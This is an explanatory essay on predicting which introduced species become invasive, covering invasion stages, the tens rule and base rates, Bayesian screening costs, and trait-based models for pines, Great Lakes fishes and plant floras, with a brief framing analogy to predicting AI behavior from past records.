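# Why a species' record of past invasions predicts new ones better than its traits, and what this suggests about predicting AI behavior

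## What is an invasive species, and what would a prediction of invasion have to say?

An invasive species is one that people have moved outside its native range, deliberately or accidentally, and that now breeds there without help and spreads. Most organisms that people move never get that far. Ecologists call any species moved this way introduced, and they call it established (botanists say "naturalized") once it sustains its own breeding population. In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity science, put the number of introduced species at more than 37,000. It classed more than 3,500 of them as harmful invaders, with costs above $423 billion a year, according to the Swiss Academy of Sciences' summary, *The thematic assessment report on invasive alien species and their control*.

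A border service cannot inspect everything, but if it knew which species would invade, it could search cargo for those and let the rest through. Ecologists have tried to predict invasions from a species' biology, the climate of the places it comes from, the volume of traffic that carries it, and whether it has already invaded somewhere else. A species' invasion record takes the least biological knowledge to use, and it has been among the most reliable predictors. People who want to predict what an AI model will do have a similar choice between studying the computations inside it and looking at what it has done before.

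### One mussel, stage by stage

Ecologists commonly divide an invasion into four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. The IPBES glossary entry *invasion stages* pairs them with the barriers that can stop a species: geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal and environment. Impact, the ecological or economic change that the species causes, usually comes last in descriptions of invasion, but Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2024) note in *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon* that it can begin at any stage.

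The zebra mussel (*Dreissena polymorpha*), a striped mollusk less than five centimeters long, has passed every stage of invasion on two continents. It is native to the Black, Caspian and Azov seas. Over the past 200 years it has spread through Europe along canals and shipping routes, reaching the London docks in the 1820s, the mouth of the Rhine by 1827 and Ireland by 1993, according to the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service's *Zebra Mussel (Dreissena polymorpha) Ecological Risk Screening Summary* (2020).

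Transport comes first. The mussel's larvae are microscopic and swim freely for up to a month, so a ship that pumps in harbor water as ballast can take them aboard. North American populations generally tolerate salinity only up to about 4 parts per thousand, far below that of the open ocean, so a full exchange of ballast water at sea should eliminate most larvae. US and Canadian rules require such an exchange, but Ricciardi and Rasmussen warned in *Predicting the identity and impact of future biological invaders* (1998) that some ships do not comply and that incomplete exchanges are common. Adults can also travel overland on boat trailers, surviving for several days if the air is cool and damp. California's inspectors have found mussels on the hull or in the motor compartment of at least nineteen boats.

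Introduction means release into the new environment. The zebra mussel was probably introduced to North America when an ocean-going ship emptied its ballast tanks in Lake St. Clair, a small lake between Lakes Huron and Erie. Biologists found the mussel there in June 1988. *Distribution and dispersal of the zebra mussel (Dreissena polymorpha)* (1991) dates the release to late 1986, based on shell lengths and a review of older surveys. The release may have been earlier, since NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*, an entry in a database of introduced species, lists finds in Lake Erie from between April and November 1986. Official pages often give 1988, the year the mussel was discovered, as its date of arrival.

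A species can also be carried across an ocean or a continent without escaping its container. In March 2021 the US Geological Survey learned that live zebra mussels had been found hidden in decorative moss balls at an aquarium shop, and further reports of infested moss balls came from more than 25 states. A mussel in a home aquarium has been transported, but it will reach a lake only if someone dumps out the tank.

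Zebra mussels have difficulty establishing, even though a female can release up to a million eggs in a season. The larvae have to settle on something solid, and the U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service attributes 99 percent of larval deaths to this stage, when larvae land on unsuitable surfaces. North American populations also need about 10 milligrams of calcium per liter of water to start a shell and 25 to keep it growing, and they do badly where oxygen is low, as it is at the bottom of central Lake Erie. Larvae can therefore be present without an established population, so the news of larvae in the Colorado River on the National Invasive Species Information Center's *Zebra Mussel* page doesn't by itself show that the mussel has established there.

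The zebra mussel became established in the Great Lakes and then spread. By the end of the 1990 breeding season it lived from the head of the St. Clair River through Lake Erie and into the Welland Canal, and it reached all five Great Lakes in less than ten years, according to USGS's *Invasive Zebra Mussels*. Larvae drifted downstream, and adults were carried on barges and pleasure boats. Even related species can spread very differently. The round goby and the tubenose goby, two small fishes in the same family and from the same part of the world as the mussel, both arrived in the Great Lakes around 1990. More than a decade later the round goby had reached Lakes Michigan, Erie and Ontario and the St. Lawrence River, while the tubenose goby still lived in small, isolated populations, according to Anthony Ricciardi's *Predicting the impacts of an introduced species from its invasion history* (2003).

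An invasive species can also have an impact on the places it invades. Zebra mussels reached densities of 700,000 per square meter at one Michigan power plant and have narrowed pipes at water treatment works by two-thirds. They also settle on native mussels and smother them. At 29 sites in Lake St. Clair, surveyors collected 281 native mussels of 18 species in 1986, before anyone had found zebra mussels in the lake, and only six native mussels of five species in 1994.

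European biologists have rarely reported such a collapse. Ricciardi offers several possible reasons: few people looked, the invader usually lives at lower densities in Europe, and European mussels may have adapted to it when it lived farther north and west before the last ice age. He writes the general relation as

Impact = A × F × C

where A is the abundance of the invader, F the effect of each individual, and C the composition of the community it enters. C is not a number that anyone can look up, so the formula works better as a reminder than as a calculation. What it does make plain is that a species can spread just as widely in two places and do far more damage in one of them.

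### Spread or harm

Ecologists use the word "invasive" in two senses. Some call a species invasive if it spreads widely. Haubrock and colleagues favor this sense because a spreading species may do damage later in another place, and because damage is harder and costlier to demonstrate than spread. They also prefer to apply the word to populations rather than species, because "no species is invasive everywhere". Others require that the species also do harm. IPBES uses this second sense in its count of 3,500 invasive species. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service likewise rates the zebra mussel's history of invasiveness as "High" because the mussel has established itself abroad and caused documented damage.

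If one team checks its forecasts against spread and another checks them against harm, the two have predicted different things, even if both report success with "invasive species". For example, a forecaster who had read everything known in 1985 about the zebra mussel in Europe would have had good grounds to expect it to spread in North America, but much weaker grounds to expect it to wipe out native mussels.

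### Explaining an invasion and predicting one

Once a species has invaded, people can easily find reasons for its success. Adult zebra mussels anchor themselves with tough threads, which no native North American freshwater mussel has as an adult. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service quotes an account that lists these threads among the causes of the mussel's success, and the account is probably right. But it covers only one species, which succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many other thread-making mussels arrived in ballast water and died out.

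In a 2002 chapter titled *Evaluating Predictive Systems*, a committee of the US National Research Council distinguished predicting how likely something is to happen from explaining why it happened. The committee said that any scientific system for predicting invasions must be open to outside inspection and review, have a logical framework built on independent factors that observation or experiment has shown to matter, and give the same answer whoever applies it.

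In 1980 the Canadian government hired consultants to study the organisms in ships' ballast water. They reported in 1981 that European vessels were bringing live zebra mussel larvae to the Great Lakes, and they forecast that the species would establish itself in North America. Administrators ignored the warning. Ricciardi and Rasmussen suggest this was perhaps because so many people thought such forecasts hopeless. They also argue that a focused search would have identified the mussel as a likely invader, because its European range was expanding and its larvae could travel in ballast water. That argument is weaker evidence than the 1981 forecast, because they made it ten years after the mussel was discovered in North America. Their list of 17 other animals from the Black and Caspian region, by contrast, names species that had not yet arrived, so it could turn out wrong. But it calls them "probable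 future immigrants" without giving odds or dates.

A prediction of invasion has to give a time frame, because an introduced species can stay scarce for decades before it spreads. People introduced the Nile perch to Lake Victoria in about 1954, and it remained a minor part of the lake's fauna until the 1980s, so a forecast that it would stay harmless would have looked correct for about 25 years. Then its numbers grew rapidly, and together with pollution it probably wiped out many of the lake's native fish species, perhaps hundreds.

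A species has to get through every stage of an invasion, so the likelihood of invasion is the product of the chances at each stage. With an even chance at each of four stages, it is one in sixteen. The National Academies committee found that a US Department of Agriculture procedure added scores instead, which allows an easy stage to make up for a nearly impossible one. In one case the assessors considered cape tulips, poisonous South African plants that might arrive as a contaminant in Australian oats. They scored five events on each of three routes at 1, 3 or 5. The total was 63, and anything above 25 counted as high. The "low" band ran from 7 to 14, but fifteen scores of at least 1 must total at least 15, so the assessors could not have rated the likelihood as low.

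A usable prediction, then, names the species and the region, says which stage the species will reach and by when, and attaches a likelihood.

### Four kinds of evidence

A *trait* is a measurable property of the organism, such as seed mass, growth rate or temperature tolerance. Ricciardi and Rasmussen list eleven attributes that biologists have proposed for successful aquatic invaders, including rapid growth, early maturity and a broad diet, and note that each has exceptions.

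*Climate match* is how similar the target region's climate is to the climates where the species already lives. The U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service gives the zebra mussel a score of 0.84 for the 48 contiguous US states, meaning that 84 percent of the points it checked rated 6 or more on a ten-point scale of similarity. A score of 0.103 or higher counts as high. But the comparison includes places in North America that the mussel had already invaded, so the score partly compares North America with itself and cannot show what the method would have forecast in 1985.

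A species' *invasion history* is the record of whether and where it has invaded outside its native range, and with what effect. This record may be as crude as a yes or no.

*Propagule pressure* is how many individuals people introduce, and how often. It depends on trade and traffic as much as on the organism. It is also hard to measure. The National Academies committee thought it was important for establishment but could not say what level counts as "high".

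### Scoring a forecast

Comparing these kinds of evidence requires a way to score them. Suppose a test sorts 200 introduced species, of which 20 later spread widely and 180 do not (these counts are invented).

| | Test flags the species | Test clears the species | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads widely | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Does not | 36 | 144 | 180 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true invaders that the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90 percent. *Specificity* is the share of the other species that it clears, here 144 of 180, or 80 percent. Both figures are needed to judge a test, because one that flags every species has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero.

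Both figures also depend on what counts as an invader. Suppose only ten of the 20 spreading species do any recorded harm, and the test flagged all ten. If only harmful species count as invaders, the test's sensitivity rises to 100 percent, but its specificity falls to 77 percent because the eight other spreading species it flagged become false alarms.

A test of this kind can use traits, climate match, invasion history or propagule pressure, alone or in combination. Which of these identifies the most invaders with the fewest false alarms, and why?

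## How many introduced species become invasive, and why does the rate matter?

Published estimates of the share of introduced species that become invasive range from about one in a thousand to one in four. The estimates vary partly because plants and animals differ and partly because ecologists have counted different things. The *base rate* is the share of all candidate species, before any testing, that turn out to be invasive. Forecasters need it because a test with the same sensitivity and specificity can be right about most of the species it flags when the base rate is high and wrong about nearly all of them when it is low.

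### The tens rule

The best-known estimate is the *tens rule*, which the British ecologist Mark Williamson developed with colleagues from 1986 on and set out with Alastair Fitter in 1996 in *The varying success of invaders*. Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, a thesis on Australia's import screening, lists the rule's four states: imported but still contained, introduced (here meaning loose in the wild), established, and pest (doing economic harm). About one in ten species in each state moves on to the next, and Williamson counted anything from 5 to 20 percent as "about one in ten".

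If 10 percent of species pass each of the three steps, 0.1 percent of imported species become pests, as do 1 percent of those that get loose. The allowed range of 5 to 20 percent per step compounds over the three steps, so the share of imported species that become pests can be anywhere from one in 8,000 to one in 125. Smith cites an estimate that 0.23 percent of the plants imported to Australia have become weeds, which is within that range.

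The evidence behind the rule was thin. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, point out that the original analysis covered small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. The 10 percent figure came from a general idea that most species fail, not from a model.

### Testing the rule

Vertebrates fit the tens rule worst. In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2005) checked which of all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent had been introduced to the other, established there and spread. People had introduced only about 5 percent of the native species in either direction, but about half of those established, and about half of the established species spread.

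A vertebrate that people introduce across the Atlantic has about a 25 percent chance (half of a half) of becoming invasive, meaning that it spreads widely. *Undesirable Expatriates*, a summary from the Cary Institute, where Jeschke and Strayer worked, contrasts this with the 1 percent estimate that dominated risk assessments at the time.

One comparison between two continents could be a fluke, so Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, gathered 74 published tests of the rule. They counted a result between 5 and 20 percent as support, anything above 25 percent as evidence against, and the rest as undecided. Only 28 percent of the tests supported the rule. Support was higher for plants and invertebrates than for vertebrates, but it didn't exceed half of the tests in any group. Fifty of the 74 tests covered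 establishment and only seven covered the step from transport to release, so we know much less about how often imported species get loose.

Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, pooled 102 tests from 65 publications and averaged the rates. About half of vertebrates and about a quarter of plants and invertebrates got through each step. They proposed replacing the tens rule with a 50 percent rule for vertebrates and a 25 percent rule for other organisms. About a quarter of established species did significant damage, compared with a tenth under the tens rule, and so did about 16 percent of introduced species, compared with 1 percent under the rule. Fewer studies have measured harm, so these two figures are less certain.

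Pfadenhauer and Bradley have by far the largest count for plants, with 9,501 established species and 2,924 invasive ones. They call a plant invasive if it has negative impacts, whereas Jeschke and Strayer measure spread. On average, 17 percent of the established plants in a country were invasive, and 25 percent of those on a continent. Among places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native species, the rate ran from 7.2 to 33.8 percent. It was higher on islands than on mainlands, and higher in the tropics, which many ecologists had thought resistant to invasion.

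NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from the authors' research center, suggests a "twenties rule" worldwide. But the average for northeastern US states and Canadian provinces was 11.1 percent, so the tens rule still works there.

The invasion rate is probably higher for continents than for countries because a plant has to do harm in only one country to count as invasive for the whole continent. Suppose the same ten plants have established in two neighboring countries, and two of them are invasive in each, but only one is invasive in both. Each country has a rate of 20 percent, but the region has a rate of 30 percent, because three of the ten plants are invasive in at least one country.

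The figures also rise over time. People keep introducing the same species to the same places, and some later attempts succeed where earlier ones failed. Repeating a 1990s survey with the same list of species will therefore usually show that more of them have established. Lonsdale (2010) notes in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* that some plants can take hundreds of years to start spreading, so some introduced species that are harmless today will probably become invasive.

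### Failures that nobody recorded

A more serious objection is that success rates like these are too high because failed introductions often leave no trace. If a plant escapes from a garden and dies the next winter, probably no one will record it. Australia's settlers deliberately introduced more than 200 plant species in their first 20 years, according to Smith, but no reliable record exists of how many more came later.

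Suppose that 100 species get loose and ten establish, as the tens rule predicts. If 60 of the 90 failures go unrecorded, a researcher will find ten successes among 40 known introductions and report a rate of 25 percent. So the 25 percent that Jeschke and Pyšek propose for plants could, at the establishment step, be a true rate of 10 percent inflated by unrecorded failures.

It is much harder to explain the high rate for vertebrates by unrecorded failures. For a true rate of 10 percent to look like 50 percent, 80 of every 90 failures would have to go unrecorded. Jeschke and Strayer chose vertebrates partly because people often introduced them on purpose and kept better records. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, a mathematical study of how populations spread, cites a global data set in which 744 of 1,466 bird introductions, or 51 percent, failed to establish. The success rate is therefore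 about half even when documented failures are counted. However, the data set counts introductions, and people introduced some species many times, so the share of bird species that established could be different.

The objection also applies mainly to establishment, because people can still find a species that has established. In Jeschke and Pyšek's data, more than 30 percent of established species went on to spread. Pfadenhauer and Bradley's rates also start from established plants. Botanists may overlook harmless established plants more often than harmful ones, which would inflate those rates somewhat, but they are still more likely to record them than plants that died out a century ago.

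My reading of the numbers would be too strong if it declared the tens rule dead everywhere.

 For plants, a true establishment rate near 10 percent remains possible. For vertebrates it does not look plausible.

### What a flag is worth

Developers of weed screens have reported that their tests catch roughly 90 percent of invaders and wrongly flag roughly 10 percent of harmless species. If a test with those rates screened 10,000 introduced species, and 1 percent were invasive, as the tens rule predicts, it would flag 90 of the 100 invaders and 990 of the 9,900 harmless species. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged species, or about 8 percent, would be invasive.

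Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate:

P(invasive | flagged) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the share of harmless species that the test wrongly flags, and *b* is the base rate. At a base rate of 17 percent the formula gives 0.153 / (0.153 + 0.083), or 65 percent. At 25 percent it gives 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075), or 75 percent. The share of the test's flags that are correct therefore rises from one in twelve to three in four.

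The 1 percent base rate is a share of introduced species, while the 17 and 25 percent rates are shares of established plants, so they aren't interchangeable. A land manager deciding which established plants to control can start from 17 percent, but a border officer considering a new plant needs a lower rate because the plant may never establish. If a quarter of introduced plants establish and 17 percent of those become invasive, the base rate for introduced plants is about 4 percent, and a flag is right about 29 percent of the time. The base rate for imported plants is lower still, since many never leave the greenhouse.

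The rates for imports and introductions are easy to mix up. *Predicting biofuel invasiveness*, a comparison of biofuel plants with crops and weeds, cites Williamson and Fitter for a rate below 0.1 percent of "introductions". Under the tens rule, 0.1 percent is the rate for imports, and the rate for introductions is 1 percent.

The base rate also helps explain a long disagreement among ecologists. In 1996 Michael Crawley called attempts to predict the outcome of an introduction futile, while other researchers were reporting screens that identified weeds with impressive accuracy. Lonsdale argues that both sides could be right. Harmless species so greatly outnumber weeds among arriving plants that a screen can recognize most weeds and still raise far more false alarms than correct warnings.

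Researchers won't see this problem if they test a screen on a list made up mostly of well-known weeds. The list used to develop Australia's weed risk assessment, a scored questionnaire for proposed plant imports, had 286 weeds and 84 other plants. On that list, which was 77 percent weeds, about 97 percent of the species flagged by the test in the example above would be weeds.

In *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*, Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung corrected for this imbalance by resampling the list with far fewer weeds. They found that the probability of a plant being a weed, given its score, depended heavily on the assumed base rate. The probabilities were therefore uncertain, because nobody knew that rate well.

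### When to ignore a good test

In *When to ignore advice* (1999), Carey Smith, Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune argued that a border service may do better to disregard warnings if most of them are false. They said that whether to use a test depends on its accuracy, the harm from admitting a pest and the loss from refusing a useful plant.

In the example with 10,000 species, refusing everything flagged keeps out 90 invaders and turns away 990 harmless species. That is eleven harmless species for each invader. Refusal therefore pays only if an invader does more than eleven times as much damage as the country loses by turning away a harmless species. If the ratio is lower, the country is better off letting the flagged species in, even though the test is a good one. In general the break-even ratio is

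(1 − b) / b × f / s

The test also has an upper limit. It clears 8,910 harmless species and misses ten invaders, so if the loss from admitting an invader is more than 891 times the loss from refusing a harmless species, it makes sense to refuse the cleared species too. The test changes the decision only between the lower and upper limits. The table gives both for several base rates, as multiples of the loss from acting against a harmless species.

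| Base rate | Share of | Flagged species that are invasive | Acting on flags pays above | Acting against every species pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | imported species (tens rule) | 0.9% | 111 | 8,991 |
| 1% | introduced species (tens rule) | 8% | 11 | 891 |
| 17% | established plants, by country | 65% | 0.54 | 44 |
| 25% | established plants, by continent | 75% | 0.33 | 27 |

When the invasion rate is 17 percent, acting on a flag is worthwhile even if an invader does only about half as much harm as mistakenly acting against a harmless plant. When the rate is 0.1 percent, the invader has to do more than a hundred times as much harm.

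Supporters of screening reply that invaders often do cost that much. Weeds were costing Australian agriculture more than 3.3 billion dollars a year when Smith wrote, and the country had gained about one major weed per year of European settlement. A mistaken introduction is also hard to reverse. In 1905 five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague, and their descendants spread across Europe in less than three decades.

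A refused plant, on the other hand, may be worth very little. Smith describes 463 grasses and legumes that people introduced to northern Australia as pasture. Thirteen percent became weeds, and fewer than 1 percent became useful pasture plants without causing weed problems. If the government had refused all of them, it would have avoided more than a dozen weeds for each trouble-free pasture plant it lost. Pasture plants are an extreme case, since people choose them to grow well with little care. Banning a popular garden plant or a new crop could mean losing much more.

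Caley and colleagues found that the Australian system's decisions, though not always accurate, were consistent with a high expected cost of letting in a weed. An agency that refuses any plant with more than a 5 percent chance of becoming a weed acts as if admitting a weed is at least 19 times as costly as refusing a harmless plant. That policy is coherent even if most of the refused plants would have been harmless. But we have only inferred the figure of 19 from the agency's choices, and we would have to measure the costs to find out whether it is too high or too low.

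Hulme (2012) argues in *Weed risk assessment* that screening protocols are usually not accurate enough for such low base rates. He would shift effort from prevention toward adaptive management, which takes into account that prediction is difficult.

A better test could also change the balance, but when invaders are rare, a test is useful mainly if it can recognize harmless species. At a base rate of 1 percent, raising the sensitivity from 90 to 100 percent lowers the break-even ratio only from 11 to 9.9. Halving the false alarms, from 10 to 5 percent of harmless species, lowers it from 11 to 5.5.

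## How well do a species' traits predict invasion?

The best-known list of invader traits is a poor guide to which species are harmless. The botanist Herbert Baker listed the traits of an "ideal weed" in 1965 and again in 1974. They included quick growth to maturity, heavy seed production, small seeds that travel easily, tolerance of many environments, and *phenotypic plasticity*, the ability of plants with the same genes to grow differently in different conditions.

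Many plants that have never invaded anywhere have several of these traits, as the National Academies committee noted, even though each trait would plausibly help a plant in a new country. An officer who refused every plant that fitted the list would therefore refuse a lot of harmless ones. The list also misses some invaders. Wild watsonia and two-leaf cape tulip have invaded Australia, and *Gunnera tinctoria* has invaded Ireland, though they have none of the traits that people usually associate with invaders.

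Baker's list mainly described weeds of farmland and other disturbed ground, and a plant that invades an intact forest may need different traits. The list also covered only successful species, as did the account of the zebra mussel's threads.

Later researchers did compare invaders with other species, but their results were inconsistent. Parker (2001), in *Prediction and prevention of plant invasions*, reviewed the literature and found that many traits had correlated with invasiveness in individual surveys, but few were consistent predictors. Hayes and Barry raised the same problem in a later review. Parker found that one of the most useful predictors was weedy behavior elsewhere, which isn't a trait. She did see some success in prediction within particular groups of species, including pines.

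### Pines

Pines are useful for testing whether traits predict invasion. Foresters have planted many pine species far outside their native ranges, so ecologists can compare the species that spread with those that had the chance but didn't.

Rejmánek and Richardson made this comparison for 24 pine species in 1996 using *discriminant analysis*, which scores each species by multiplying each of its measurements by a weight and adding the results. The analyst chooses the weights that best separate the scores of invasive pines from those of non-invasive ones, and can then score a new species and assign it to the group whose scores are closer to its own.

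Three traits distinguished the invasive pines from the non-invasive ones. The invasive pines had lighter seeds, first reproduced at a younger age and produced large seed crops more often. This makes biological sense, since wind carries light seeds farther and a tree that seeds early and often has more chances to produce a seedling somewhere suitable.

When Rejmánek and Richardson later looked at other conifers, the pattern held up fairly well. Many rare and endangered conifers, such as *Torreya* and the *Araucaria* species, have heavy seeds and mature slowly. This supports the pattern only indirectly, because a tree can be rare at home for reasons that have little to do with how it would spread abroad.

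Stone pine and yew have the traits of non-invasive conifers but spread anyway, because animals carry their seeds. Conifers with very light seeds, under 5 milligrams, mostly regenerate or invade only on wet ground, preferably bare mineral soil. Seed mass predicts spread in pines largely because it affects how far the wind carries a seed and how well the seedling survives, so the relationship changes when birds move the seeds or the ground is dry.

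### Fishes in the Great Lakes

In 2002 two biologists at the University of Notre Dame built a set of models for fishes in the Great Lakes. They worked from an unusually good list of 24 introduced fishes that had established there and 21 that people had introduced without success. For each fish they gathered up to 25 characteristics, covering its life history, habitat needs, invasion history and use by people. They modeled establishment, speed of spread and nuisance separately. They counted a fish as a nuisance if people perceived it as one, which is close to the harm sense of "invasive".

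| What the model predicts | Method | What pointed toward it | Correct on the fitted fishes | Correct under cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | Discriminant analysis | Faster growth, wider temperature and salinity tolerance, a history of invasion | 87% | 83% |
| Establishment | Decision tree | A combination of cold tolerance, diet breadth and two measures of growth | 94% | 82% |
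| Quick spread | Discriminant analysis | Slower growth, poor survival in warm water, wider temperature tolerance | 94% | 90% |
| Nuisance | Discriminant analysis | Smaller eggs, wider salinity tolerance, survival in colder water | 89% | 80% |

The first percentage in each row is the share of fishes the model sorted correctly when it was built from those same fishes. *Cross-validation* is a harder test, in which the analyst builds the model from some of the fishes and uses it to predict the rest. Accuracy was lower under cross-validation in every row, by as much as 12 points for the decision tree. Still, guessing that every introduced fish would establish would have been correct for only 24 of 45, or 53 percent, so a result above 80 percent is a large improvement.

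People often cite this work as a success for traits, but one of the four variables in the first model is invasion history. Written out, the establishment score was

score = constant + 0.070 × growth + 0.143 × temperature range + 1.58 × salinity tolerance + 1.46 × history

so one step on the history variable raised a fish's score about as much as ten steps of temperature range. The decision tree, on the other hand, made no use of history and did almost as well under cross-validation. The difference of one percentage point is less than one fish. For these fishes, then, a good set of traits could stand in for the record, and that is probably the best evidence in favor of traits that anyone has produced.

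The analysis covers only 45 fish species, though. If 25 characteristics had nothing to do with establishment, and each had a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck, we would still expect one or two to look significant. Cross-validation fully guards against this only if the analyst selects the variables again in each round.

The biologists then applied the models to fishes from the Black and Caspian region, the source of the zebra mussel. Only 66 of 110 species had enough data. The discriminant analysis classified 24 as able to establish in the Great Lakes and the decision tree classified 36, with 22 on both lists. The models disagreed about nearly a quarter of the 66 species, even though they had been almost equally accurate on the fishes whose outcomes were known.

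Of the 22 fishes on both lists, the models predicted that 16 would spread quickly and that five of those would become nuisances: the tyulka (a small relative of the herring), the Eurasian minnow, the Black Sea silverside, the European perch and the monkey goby. Ricciardi and Rasmussen had already warned about the tyulka and the monkey goby in 1998, without a statistical model. All of these forecasts assume that someone introduces the fish, so they can't be tested on a species that never reaches the lakes.

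### The silver carp

The models also made predictions for 14 fishes that people might bring in for farming, bait, sport or the pet trade. One was the silver carp, a large Asian fish that filters plankton from the water. Both establishment models predicted it would establish in the Great Lakes if introduced. The other two models predicted it would spread slowly and not be a nuisance.

By then the silver carp had spread quickly through the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. It leaps out of the water when startled, and it was hitting boaters hard enough to injure them. The nuisance model used egg size, salinity tolerance and cold tolerance, none of which is related to leaping. Anyone who had looked up the fish's record in Illinois would have expected it to be a nuisance.

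The biologists themselves advised caution about this forecast because few of the fishes used to build the models leap. They also limited it to the lakes, excluding tributaries and large rivers. They gave the same warning about the black carp, which the models predicted would fail in the Great Lakes. Black carp eat mollusks, which are abundant in the lakes.

More than twenty years later, the silver carp forecast is still untested. The adult population in the Illinois Waterway ends about 47 miles and two locks from Lake Michigan and has not advanced in over ten years, according to the Invasive Carp Regional Coordinating Committee's *Invasive Carp Action Plan for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Crews caught one live silver carp beyond the waterway's electric barrier in 2017 and another in 2022, but they have found no sign of breeding there.

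In August 2026 Illinois officials announced that they had found juvenile invasive carp 80 miles from Lake Michigan, farther upriver than routine monitoring had found juveniles before (Alliance for the Great Lakes, *Invasive Carp Now Only 80 Miles from Entering the Great Lakes*, 2026). This was the closest known sighting only for juveniles, although Michigan Public's *Invasive carp get closer to Lake Michigan* (2026) reported it as the closest the fish were known to have come.

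The carp's absence from the lakes doesn't support the forecast of slow spread, because people are working hard to keep it out. The agencies' 2026 plan includes about $72 million for projects against four species of carp and aims to remove at least a million pounds of fish a year from the upper Illinois River. The Invasive Carp Regional Coordinating Committee credits removal, deterrents and monitoring with keeping the carp from advancing. Byrne (2026), in *Construction Resumes On Illinois Carp Barrier Project*, reported in September that builders had resumed work on another set of barriers, at Brandon Road, after a federal stop-work order.

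The black carp forecast is also untested. The fish is spreading in the Illinois River, but the farthest upstream catch was about 124 river miles and six locks from Lake Michigan.

Grass carp, a third Asian species, live in Lake Erie and breed in three rivers that flow into it. A carp that needs a river for spawning can evidently still live in a Great Lake, which is a reason to doubt the distinction between the lakes and their tributaries. Silver carp's record in rivers may therefore matter more for the lakes than the 2002 caveat suggested. We can't say that the record predicted better than the traits here, because neither forecast has been tested in the lakes. In the rivers, where the fish did arrive, the forecast based on the record was right and the one based on traits did not apply.

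### Whole floras

The pines are one genus, and the Great Lakes models covered only fish in one group of lakes. Trait models have done worse with a region's whole mix of plants. The National Academies committee describes a 1999 test by Goodwin, McAllister and Fahrig, who compared invasive and non-invasive European plants in New Brunswick, Canada. They used three traits: life cycle (annual or perennial), height and flowering period. Height and flowering period were significant in the model, but its predictions were no better than random.

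When the team added the size of each plant's geographic range, the new model kept only range size and dropped the traits, and its predictions were decidedly better than random. The committee found this disheartening, because people are also more likely to carry a widespread plant to another continent. Range size could predict invasion because widespread plants tolerate more conditions, because they are moved more often, or both.

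A trait's link to invasiveness can be statistically significant and still too weak to be useful for prediction. Suppose that invasive plants are on average half a standard deviation taller than harmless ones, and that heights in both groups follow a bell curve. A sample of several hundred plants of each kind would show the difference clearly. But if we called every plant taller than the midpoint between the two averages invasive, and the rest harmless, we would be right only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

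Studies have linked invasiveness in plants to traits such as fast growth and large size, including a 2010 meta-analysis by Van Kleunen, Weber and Fischer that pooled comparisons of invasive and non-invasive plants. Klonner, Fischer and colleagues (2016) accept these links in *A Source Area Approach Demonstrates Moderate Predictive Ability*, but say the traits have mostly been moderate at best at distinguishing invasive plants from non-invasive ones.

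Klonner and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 1,402 non-woody plants native to Austria. They counted as invasive the 305 that a global compendium of weeds listed as environmental weeds. The best model they could build from 14 characteristics explained about 46 percent of the variation in invasiveness. This measure is different from the share of plants classified correctly. Calling every plant harmless would be right for the 78 percent that were not invasive, but would explain none of the variation.

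Some of that 46 percent also has little to do with the plant's biology. The most informative single characteristic was whether a plant grows in the lowlands, which explained 29 percent by itself. Maximum height explained about 5 percent. Lowland plants may be better suited to the places that get invaded, but people also live, farm and load cargo mostly in the lowlands, so lowland plants have more chances to be carried elsewhere. A model that relies on lowland habitat is therefore partly predicting which plants people transport.

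The other result was that the invasive plants were more varied than random sets of 305 plants from the same flora. This surprised the team, who had expected invaders to resemble one another more than plants in general do, as a recognizable "invader profile" would require. Because invaders are so varied, a screen that looks for one profile will miss many of them, and widening the profile to include them will also flag harmless plants.

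### Splitting invasion into separate outcomes

Some ecologists think traits are hard to link to invasion because the word "invasive" covers different kinds of spread. One plant may take over a single meadow while another grows sparsely across a whole state, and a study that groups them together may average out the effects of the traits that matter.

In *Plant functional traits reflect different dimensions of species invasiveness* (2021), Palma, Vesk and colleagues tested how well traits predict invasion, using 251 introduced herbs in the Australian state of Victoria. They measured how fast each plant had spread, how much ground it covered where it grew, how large an area it occupied and how varied its environments were. They also classified the plants as invasive or not in six ways, based on official lists, published literature and expert rankings.

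The six classifications differed widely. The legal list of noxious weeds classed 27 of the 251 herbs as invasive, and the most inclusive ranking classed 233 as invasive. No trait was consistently related to invasiveness under all six. These differences in classification alone could explain much of the conflict among trait studies.

The separate measurements made more sense. Tall plants with light seeds spread faster, while plants with heavy seeds covered more ground locally. Heavy seeds also went with fast spread if animals carried them, much as with the stone pine. So whether heavy seeds make a plant invasive depends on the kind of success being measured. Even so, the models explained less than 15 percent of the variation in any of the four measurements, and Palma and colleagues think the models may be of limited use for prediction.

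A larger analysis got better figures. In *Decoupling the dimensions of plant invasion success reveals divergent trait syndromes*, Nunez-Mir, Bradley and Guo studied 622 invasive plants in the continental United States, using 16 traits. Their models explained 35 percent of the variation in how many kinds of region a plant occupied, 23 percent in the size of its invaded range and 21 percent in its local abundance. For woody plants alone, the figures rose to 52, 37 and 34 percent.

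The traits associated with abundance also differed between woody and herbaceous plants. Abundant herbs tended to be tall, with large leaves and heavy seeds, which helps them crowd out their neighbors. Abundant woody plants tended to tolerate warmth and dry, alkaline soil. A model that pools the two groups will therefore obscure both patterns.

I would not read these figures as showing that traits can now do a border service's job.

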